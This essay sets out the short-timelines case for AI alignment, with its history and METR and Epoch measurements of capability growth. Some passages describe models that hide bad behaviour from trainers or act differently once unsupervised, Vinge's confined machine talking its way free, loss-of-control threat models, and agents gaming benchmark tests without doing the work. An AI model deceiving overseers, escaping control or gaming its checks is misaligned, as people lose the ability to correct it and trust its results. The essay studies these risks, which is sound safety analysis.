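# The Case That Advanced AI May Come Soon and That Alignment Is Therefore Urgent

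## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

The short-timelines case for AI alignment is an argument about preparation. Its supporters hold that artificial intelligence may become able to do most expert work within a few years, that nobody may know by then how to make such systems reliably do what people intend, and that the work of finding out should therefore not wait. A timeline, in this debate, is a forecast of when AI reaches some stated milestone, and a good one gives a probability for each date. Some supporters want more research money and others want an international halt to the building of stronger systems, but they share a skeleton:

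1. AI abilities are growing fast and could reach a dangerous level within years.
2. The means of aligning and controlling such systems may not be ready by then.
3. Nobody knows the date, the loss could be irreversible, and preparation takes time.
4. So work on alignment should start now or, where it has started, speed up.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) put a related argument into numbered premises so that an opponent could see exactly what they have to deny and what follows from denying it. Someone who expects progress to stall denies the first premise, and someone who expects ordinary product testing to make powerful systems safe as they arrive denies the second. The third combines several claims, of which irreversibility is the most open to attack, since people can learn from mistakes that turn out to be small and correctable. The list also leaves unstated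 the premise that starting alignment work now would help enough to justify the effort. A critic can accept the first three lines and still reject the fourth by arguing that today's methods will not carry over to future systems.

The conclusion that alignment is urgent can hold even if dangerous AI is not certain to come, nobody can name the year, and disaster is less likely than not. Suppose, for illustration, that a legislator puts the chance of dangerous AI within ten years at 20%, the chance that alignment and control are not ready in that case at 25%, and the chance that the failure then becomes an irreversible catastrophe at 20%. The chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1%. The legislator can be 99% confident that no such catastrophe will happen in the decade and still consistently vote for alignment research, if it costs little compared with a 1% chance of losing everything.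 But an argument that worked for any probability, even one in a billion, would prove too much, so anyone judging this one has to put rough numbers on its "coulds" and "mays" and check whether the conclusion still follows.

Some forecasters hold positions like this. Before the forecast revisions of autumn 2026, an author at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at only about 6%, but said in the same post that society was massively underpreparing. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) says that superintelligence "might be built soon" and that people should prepare for that, though its forecasters could not confidently predict a specific year.

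### How developers make these systems

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units loosely inspired by brain cells. The connections between these units have adjustable strengths, called the model's "weights". Nobody writes a model's abilities by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, gives roughly the following account of how developers arrive at the weights.

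Training starts with pretraining. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. For a language model, a mistake is a bad prediction of the next piece of text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task. The next stage is post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and the algorithm makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalised ones less likely. The reward can come from people who rate the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Developers also use post-training to teach models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. By 2025, a growing share of the gains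 came from post-training and longer reasoning, whereas earlier gains had come mostly from bigger pretraining runs.

In AI, "compute" means computing power, either the chips and the infrastructure that runs them or the number of calculations they perform. Training a model takes compute, and so does running it each time someone uses it.

An agent is a model with tools (a web browser, a memory, a computer to operate) and extra software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps with little human help. If an agent has access to a company's servers, its mistakes may do damage before anyone checks its work, whereas a person still decides whether to follow a chatbot's bad advice.

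### Alignment and control

Training shapes a model's behaviour through rewards, so a developer cannot inspect the model to find out what it will pursue. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Control means limiting the harm a system can do even if it is not aligned, through containment, monitoring, security and the power to stop it. Similarly, a firm can try to hire an honest treasurer, and it can also require two signatures on every large payment to protect itself if the treasurer turns out to be dishonest.

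The hard part of alignment is getting a model to behave as intended even when nobody is checking. Holden Karnofsky, a blogger and former grantmaker, explains why in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on Cold Takes. Trial-and-error training rewards whatever looks good to human judges, so a model that behaves well and a model that hides bad behaviour well can earn the same reward. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping operation. A second worry, named after King Lear, is that good conduct under supervision is poor evidence of how a model will behave once its supervisor has handed over power. Both worries are inferences from how training works, and experiments are needed to find out how often real models behave this way.

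The distinction between alignment and control goes back at least to 1993, when the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge considered both building rules into a superhuman machine's mind and confining the machine. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected neither to work. He argued that a confined mind running a million times faster than its keepers would, over years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would then favour the rivals. The first objection assumes a machine far beyond its keepers, so it applies much less to systems only about as able as human experts, which are the systems control is most likely to work on.

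If alignment and control both fail badly enough, AI systems will operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this "loss of control", and it is the irreversible loss in the third premise. Based on evidence up to December 2025, the report found that AI systems could not yet pose this risk but were improving in relevant abilities, such as working autonomously.

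### The milestones, and why two people can name different years

"A dangerous level" is vague, and the usual substitute, AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything), is not much better, because people define it differently. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly replaces the term with a sequence of narrower milestones. Below, the plain meaning of the first milestone follows the later wording in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and the plain meanings of the next two follow *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The stricter tests come from the 2025 model.

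| Milestone | Plain meaning | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | With no human coders, the company's project moves as fast as it would with human coders and no AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | The AI chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff whose every member matches its best researcher |
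| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all mental work | Given three months and a large technology company's resources, it could fully automate 95% of US remote jobs |
| Superintelligence | AI is far better than humans at almost everything | Its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional |

The first two milestones concern AI research alone, so a company could reach both without any noticeable effect on hospitals or law firms. They are included because AI research produces the next, stronger AI.

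Suppose Ana and Ben agree on every probability. Both give even odds of an automated coder by 2027, a superhuman AI researcher by 2028, top-expert-dominating AI by 2029 and superintelligence by 2031 (the dates are invented). When a journalist asks each of them when AGI will arrive, Ana takes AGI to mean the automated coder and answers 2027, while Ben takes it to mean superintelligence and answers 2031. The headline reports a four-year disagreement between the experts, although their forecasts are the same and they only used different definitions of AGI.

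Even within a single forecast, the odds can depend on the milestone. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues judged a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, but gave top-expert-dominating AI only a 35–65% chance before 2028. Even with the milestone fixed, "the year" can mean the most likely year or the median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) based its scenario on its forecasters' most likely year, while their medians were later. When they published new medians, several newspapers compared these with the old most likely year and so exaggerated how much the forecasters had changed their minds, as the AI Futures Project complained.

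Wording alone can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 for when unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task, and 2116 for when machines would be able to automate every human occupation. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

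### Good's argument and its descendants

The first premise comes from an argument by the statistician I. J. Good, and its standard statement is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) finds a first version of Good's argument in 1959 and traces the idea of machines improving themselves and then taking control to Alan Turing in 1951.

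Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge includes this condition when quoting the passage, but Chalmers's quotation stops just before it. The condition is an early form of the alignment problem, which Good did not pursue. According to organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good, the paper also held that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

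Good thought the machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century, but it did not. Vinge, who brought the argument to a wider public, said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window with about four years left. A missed date does not refute the mechanism, but it is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about timing.

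In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument depend less on a predicted date. Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He argued that even a small probability of its coming soon deserved serious thought because the consequences would be so large, which is close to the third premise. Like Good, he also favoured building it as soon as possible, though with great care, partly because a friendly superintelligence could protect people from other dangers such as advanced nanotechnology. People can therefore agree that alignment is urgent and still disagree about how fast the rest of AI should move.

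Chalmers then gave Good's argument its most careful form. He argued that there will be human-level AI, that it will soon lead to AI beyond the most intelligent human, and that this will soon lead to AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Each step holds "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, unwillingness or deliberate prevention. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard the argument as a talk, objected in a piece for the technology-ethics institute IEET that Chalmers never defined the levels. The published paper defines them, but only by assuming that people, mice and machines can all be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Milestones defined by what an AI company could do without its staff avoid most of this difficulty.

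The modern argument can also work without Good's intelligence explosion, since steady human effort could make AI dangerously capable. If AI does speed up AI research, there will be less time between milestones to fix the problems that arise at each one.

### A strong form and a moderate one

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, defends about the strongest version of the argument. *The Problem* (2024) rests on five claims: AI progress has no ceiling at human level; superintelligence is very likely to behave in a goal-directed way; its goals are very likely to be the wrong ones; building it with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous; and a sufficiently aggressive policy response can still avert catastrophe. MIRI would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.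 It is more definite about the outcome, and expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods.

For the first claim, MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that went from no knowledge of the board game Go to surpassing every human player in three days. This is good evidence that nothing special happens at the human level, but weaker evidence about speed in other fields, because every game of Go gives an instant and exact score and much expert work does not. The extinction forecast also needs the first four claims to all be true. If a reader gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the combined probability is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, which is appalling but too low to make extinction the expected outcome.

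Moderate versions of the argument make much weaker claims. Cold Takes puts the chance of AI that can essentially automate scientific and technological progress within about 15 years at more than 10%, and treats that as enough to justify preparing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) see "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within a decade, followed by a rush of decisions that are hard to reverse. They also deny that alignment is the whole problem, because new weapons and AI-enabled autocracy would remain threats even if every system did exactly what its owner intended. If they are right, refuting the second premise would weaken the case for alignment work, but much of the case for preparation would remain.

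Claiming only a modest probability makes the argument easier to accept but harder to turn into policy, because the downside of a false alarm then counts for more. The *International AI Safety Report* describes this as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may impose useless or harmful measures if they act early but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

### The questions in order

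A reader can judge the argument by answering nine questions. The first five test the first premise, the next two test the second, and the last two test the third premise and the unstated premise that acting now helps. Taking the questions in order saves effort, because a well-founded answer of "not for many decades" to the fifth would remove most of the urgency.

1. How fast are AI abilities growing, and how good are the measurements?
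2. Can the growth continue, given the limits on chips, electricity, money and data?
3. How much does AI already speed up the research that produces better AI?
4. Do the gains appear in ordinary work, outside laboratory tests?
5. What probability does all this support for each milestone by each date?
6. Is alignment keeping pace with ability?
7. If alignment falls short, would containment, security and testing hold?
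8. While the date stays uncertain, at what point does waiting cost more than acting?
9. Which measures are worth taking now, and what would each cost if the danger turned out to be distant or unreal?

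## Measuring how fast AI abilities are growing

Researchers usually measure an AI model with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that yields a score. Benchmarks are fine for ranking models released in the same month, but they measure growth poorly because good models reach the top of the scale and stay there. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports that on MMLU, a test of subjects from history to computer science, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, every leading model has scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

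AI progressed faster on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. About 14 months later, in September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had previously solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer separates strong models from stronger ones.

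That is very fast progress in mathematics with checkable answers, but nobody can extrapolate the trend because scores can't exceed 100%. The two percentages also don't measure how much harder FrontierMath is than MMLU. Forecasters need a scale with no upper limit, preferably in units that are meaningful outside the test. In 2025, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, proposed measuring a task by how long it takes a person.

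### How METR gets from human hours to a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure for measuring it, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, formalise that procedure and re-analyse the data.

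1. **Collect tasks.** Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. The easiest take a programmer a few seconds and the hardest about 30 hours.
2. **Time skilled people on them.** METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, typically collects around four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.)
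3. **Run the models.** Each model gets tools and six independent attempts at every task.
4. **Fit a curve for each model.** The curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. **Read off the 50% point.** The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.
6. **Plot the horizons against release dates.** A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

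The curve in step 4 is a logistic one:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). Nguyen and Fithian stress that the formula does not include release dates, because this means METR found the exponential growth in the data and did not build it into the method.

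OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two points are enough to recover the whole curve relating success rate to task length: each doubling of task length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57. This gives it about a 36% chance of success on a task of four and a half hours and about a 76% chance on one of 34 minutes.

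Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% therefore cuts GPT-5's horizon by a factor of 5.5. METR reports that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so a higher standard mostly delays the date at which models reach a given task length. At 99%, the same curve would give GPT-5 a horizon of about half a minute, but nobody has checked whether the curve holds that far out. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the estimate. For jobs where a program can check the answer, 50% reliability is enough because the user can run the model again, but even 80% is low for jobs where mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

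A time horizon measures how hard a task is. People constantly misread it, most often by assuming that a model with a 27-hour horizon can work unattended for 27 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task.

"Half the time" is also an average over tasks with very different results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The comparison is with people new to the project, such as freelancers or recent hires, because METR's tasks don't depend on knowledge built up on the job. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace much of the professional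 workforce. METR itself says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

### The results from 2025 to November 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) introduced the measure. It put GPT-2, a model from 2019, at two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, at about 50 minutes, and found that the figure doubled roughly every seven months. Those two models alone give a similar rate. Going from two seconds to 50 minutes is a 1,500-fold increase, or between ten and eleven doublings, and six years divided by that is a little under seven months. If the trend continues, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a blogger's review of the paper, models should reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks somewhere between 2027 and 2031.

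METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the task set in January 2026, raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time now depended heavily on the fit's start date.

| Fit starts in | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

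(The first row of version 1.1 borrows the old estimates for the oldest models, which METR did not test again.)

Some of the apparent speed-up in growth around 2024 may come from a change in METR's tasks, since the right-hand columns differ from each other even though they cover largely the same models. Under the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions make the trend line steeper, although the models themselves did not change. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

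Soon afterwards METR started running out of tasks. It estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite.

METR's update of 20 November 2026 added new, harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted the same tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats a press account that describes the horizon as "about a work week", which looks generous, since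 27 hours is about two-thirds of a 40-hour week. Faisal also notes that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

METR also added some tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article about them, published on the day of the update. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Even so, recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design can narrowly pass the bar without being one that a busy researcher would want to run. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

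There are only a handful of these tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models fell short on them. The result still matters for the short-timelines argument, because choosing what to study next is a large part of research. An AI that writes excellent code but picks poor experiments would speed up its developers' work but could not take it over.

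### Extending the line

If the horizon was 27 hours on 20 November 2026, the time from then until it reaches a longer length of H hours is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(H / 27). A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000.

| Target | Doublings needed | If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 2.6 | 9 months (September 2027) | 18 months (June 2028) |
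| Working year | 6.2 | 22 months (October 2028) | 43 months (July 2030) |

The two forecasts differ by nine months for a month-long task and by 21 months for a year-long task. A mistake about the doubling time causes a larger error the further ahead the forecast looks.

Unlike a mistake about the doubling time, a mistake about today's level shifts every date by the same amount. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. Requiring 80% reliability would add nine months at the fast rate or 17 at the slow one, assuming it shortens the horizons of today's models by the same factor as GPT-5's. That delay is about as large as the difference that the dispute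 over the doubling time makes.

Neither rate is obviously the right one. The seven-month figure averages over a period in which developers changed their methods, and the 3.6-month figure may reflect a recent spurt. METR defends the exponential shape because, for models released up to March 2025, it fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date). METR has also seen no slowing that would justify fitting an S-shaped curve. This is a fair reply to the objection that METR assumed exponential growth, but it doesn't help predict when the growth will stop because, as METR points out, the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential.

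Recent experience should make forecasters modest. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 came about five weeks later, and in early March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecasts for software much too conservative. Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. But the highest figure in METR's November update was 27 hours, close to the original forecast. The retraction now looks premature, although the comparison is loose because the tasks had changed in between.

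For the same reason, METR's February and November figures don't form a reliable trend. METR measured them with different tasks, and the true value of the earlier one could lie anywhere between 5 and 66 hours. Going from 12 hours to 27 in about nine months implies a doubling roughly every eight months, which a reader could mistake for a dramatic slowdown. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months has a much better basis because it comes from a fit to many models.

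### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known alternative measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single ability score that Epoch AI estimates from a model's results on many benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian explain that it uses item-response theory, the statistical method that lets examiners compare students who took different tests. Epoch AI assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing these numbers so that the gap between them predicts the benchmark scores as well as possible.

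Suppose an old model and an intermediate one were both scored on an easy test, and the intermediate one and a new one were both scored on a hard test. The old and new models share no test, but comparing each with the intermediate one puts all three on the same scale. The index can therefore keep working after models max out benchmarks such as MMLU or FrontierMath, because newer tests extend the scale upwards.

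METR's method belongs to the same family, but it also ties difficulty to human working time. The ECI doesn't, so it can include many more kinds of test, and nobody has to pay programmers to take them. But its unit is arbitrary, so a rise of ten points is meaningful only in comparison with other rises. Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI, whose trend is relevant to how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines that question. Another gauge is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text and requires no tasks.

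Saying that AI is improving exponentially, or that it has stalled, requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property, so the shape of a curve may be an artifact of the scale.

The objection is right about the ECI and about words like "exponential" when people apply them to ability in general. It is weaker against a narrower claim about tasks, such as "Models can now do software tasks that take people 27 hours, and a year ago could only do much shorter ones." That claim is true or false whatever the right units of intelligence are. Forecasts should extrapolate only quantities that still have a clear meaning at the values being forecast, as a working month does.

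The two measures partly confirm each other. If both rise quickly, METR's choice of tasks and its measurements of how long people take are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the ECI uses neither. But comparing the measures can't reveal errors they share. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three metrics that leaned heavily towards programming and mathematics, fields that AI companies had targeted and where a computer can check the answer. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

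### Where the numbers go wrong

The most serious weakness of METR's test is probably that its tasks must be scored automatically. Developers need the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, so the test samples the work that models practise most. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls this a sort of selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks, and argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that time horizons in real work are far shorter.

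METR has found much the same thing. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original paper, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm. In a March 2026 study that METR's *Notes* summarises, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes they reviewed that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would, so the study is useful for interpreting benchmark scores but doesn't establish a limit on what agents can do.

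METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels. If that holds up, the growth rate on the chart might roughly carry over to other work, though the level doesn't. But the tasks in those fields could also be scored, so the comparison can't settle what happens in work that is hard to score. When a new score comes out, a useful question is what share of the results scored as successful a competent reviewer would have accepted.

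The human times are less reliable than they look on the chart. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks in version 1.1, and used expert estimates instead. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The measured times have problems too. The contractors know less about each task than someone who does the job every day, so their times are probably too long, which inflates the horizons. But METR averages only successful attempts, and leaving out the people who got stuck lowers the horizons. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, horizons went up by 28–47%.

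These problems have little effect on the estimated growth rate. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, correcting them would halve every horizon, which would lower the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Only an error that is proportionally larger or smaller on longer tasks can change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible source of such an error, which is that METR might have used stronger people on the harder tasks. If so, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR estimated, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

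METR has too few long tasks to set a reliable upper limit on its estimates for the best models. To estimate a model's time horizon, it needs tasks that the model fails. The original tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours in the data behind the Opus 4.6 estimate and reports that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. This is why the interval for that estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to eight or 20, and his colleague David Rein wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

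The width of the published interval is an easy warning sign to spot, but the remedy is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* puts the cost of two human timings for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks at over a million dollars. That works out to more than $300 an hour for 3,200 hours of work, which would cost $160,000 at METR's minimum rate. Even the higher sum is small next to what AI companies spend. Finding the people may be harder than paying them, which would explain why the new suite relies on estimated times.

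Models also game the scoring. An agent asked to make a program pass its tests may find a way to pass them without doing the work, and an automatic scorer will count that as a success. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, has several people check them, and corrects the scores. Version 1.1 also repaired or dropped tasks that were too easy to cheat on. Outsiders cannot repeat these checks because some of the tasks are private. A sudden jump in any benchmark's results deserves suspicion if nobody examined the runs.

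The mix of tasks affects the measured trend even when each task is sound. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard the 228 tasks are for AI and compared this with how long they take people. Difficulty rises with task length except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 stood at about 4 minutes in 2023 and OpenAI's o1 at about 40 minutes at the end of 2024, so most of that gain came in the range where difficulty hardly changes. Trend lines that begin in 2023 or 2024 probably overstate how much models improved in those years.

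The flat stretch cannot explain the later growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart in 2025, have time horizons of 60 and 320 minutes in version 1.1, both well above the flat stretch. These two estimates alone imply a doubling every 3.7 months. Both have wide intervals, but the result is close to the 3.6 months that METR reported a year later with harder tasks.

The chart also leaves out some public models, because METR tests them as its staff have time. METR asks readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. A developer may also keep its strongest model unreleased for months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model held back for half a year could have had about three times the horizon of the best public model when its training finished.

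## Checking whether the growth can continue

Extending METR's line to month-long or year-long tasks assumes that whatever has pushed it up will continue to do so. Developers have trained successive models with more computation and found algorithms that use it more efficiently. They have also done more reinforcement learning and let models compute for longer before answering. Growing investment has paid for all of this, and these inputs could run short at different times.

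### Effective compute

Forecasters often combine the first two inputs into one quantity:

effective compute = training computation × algorithmic efficiency

If a developer can match last year's model with a sixth of the computation, algorithmic efficiency has grown sixfold. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so if computation grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold in one year and 576-fold in two. If training computation stopped growing, effective compute would still grow sixfold a year, which is 56% of the original growth on a logarithmic scale.

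The fourfold figure is only an illustration, but the sixfold one is a published estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of their training computation have typically been too high. Outsiders tend to credit algorithms with whatever improvement computation doesn't explain, so if they overestimated the computation, they probably underestimated the contribution of algorithms.

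The two factors are not fully independent, though. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so the company calculates that the new algorithms are about 3.3 times as efficient. But some algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. If the company tried the new algorithms at the old scale of 10^25, it might find them only 2.5 times as efficient. Some of the measured algorithmic progress would therefore disappear if computation stopped growing. Davidson guesses that the effect is small if companies compare their models every few months.

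Experiments on small models give a much lower figure than sixfold. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's public training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public dataset, and trained models with up to 10^19 operations. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold. Together, that is about 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. The experiment used only published methods, at a scale ten million times smaller than 10^26, so it doesn't refute the higher estimate. Patel and Han suggest that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, which a small experiment can't detect.

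The table gives a rough conversion of compute growth into time horizons, to show how much a slowdown would matter. It assumes that the horizon's doubling rate is proportional to the rate at which effective compute doubles, and that METR's 3.6-month doubling time corresponds to the illustrative 24-fold growth. With no slowdown, the horizon reaches a working year in October 2028.

| Training computation | Algorithmic efficiency | Horizon doubles every | Delay in reaching a working year |
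|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 4-fold a year | Grows 6-fold a year | 3.6 months | None |
| Grows 2-fold a year | Grows 6-fold a year | 4.6 months | 6 months |
| Stops growing | Grows 6-fold a year | 6.4 months | 17 months |
| Stops growing | Grows 3-fold a year | 10.4 months | 42 months |

The assumption behind these figures is crude, partly because it ignores the computation that models use while answering. Still, on these figures, the horizon would grow slightly faster than METR's original seven-month doubling even if training computation stopped growing. If that freeze also halved the algorithmic gains, models would not reach year-long tasks until about the spring of 2032.

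### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Much of the progress since 2024 has come after pretraining. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, brought a one-off jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Developers scaled up reinforcement learning and answering time over the same few months, so the data can't show which mattered more. On a fourth metric, built from a test called WeirdML, Epoch saw no speed-up. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. (Epoch also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results, too few to detect a change reliably.)

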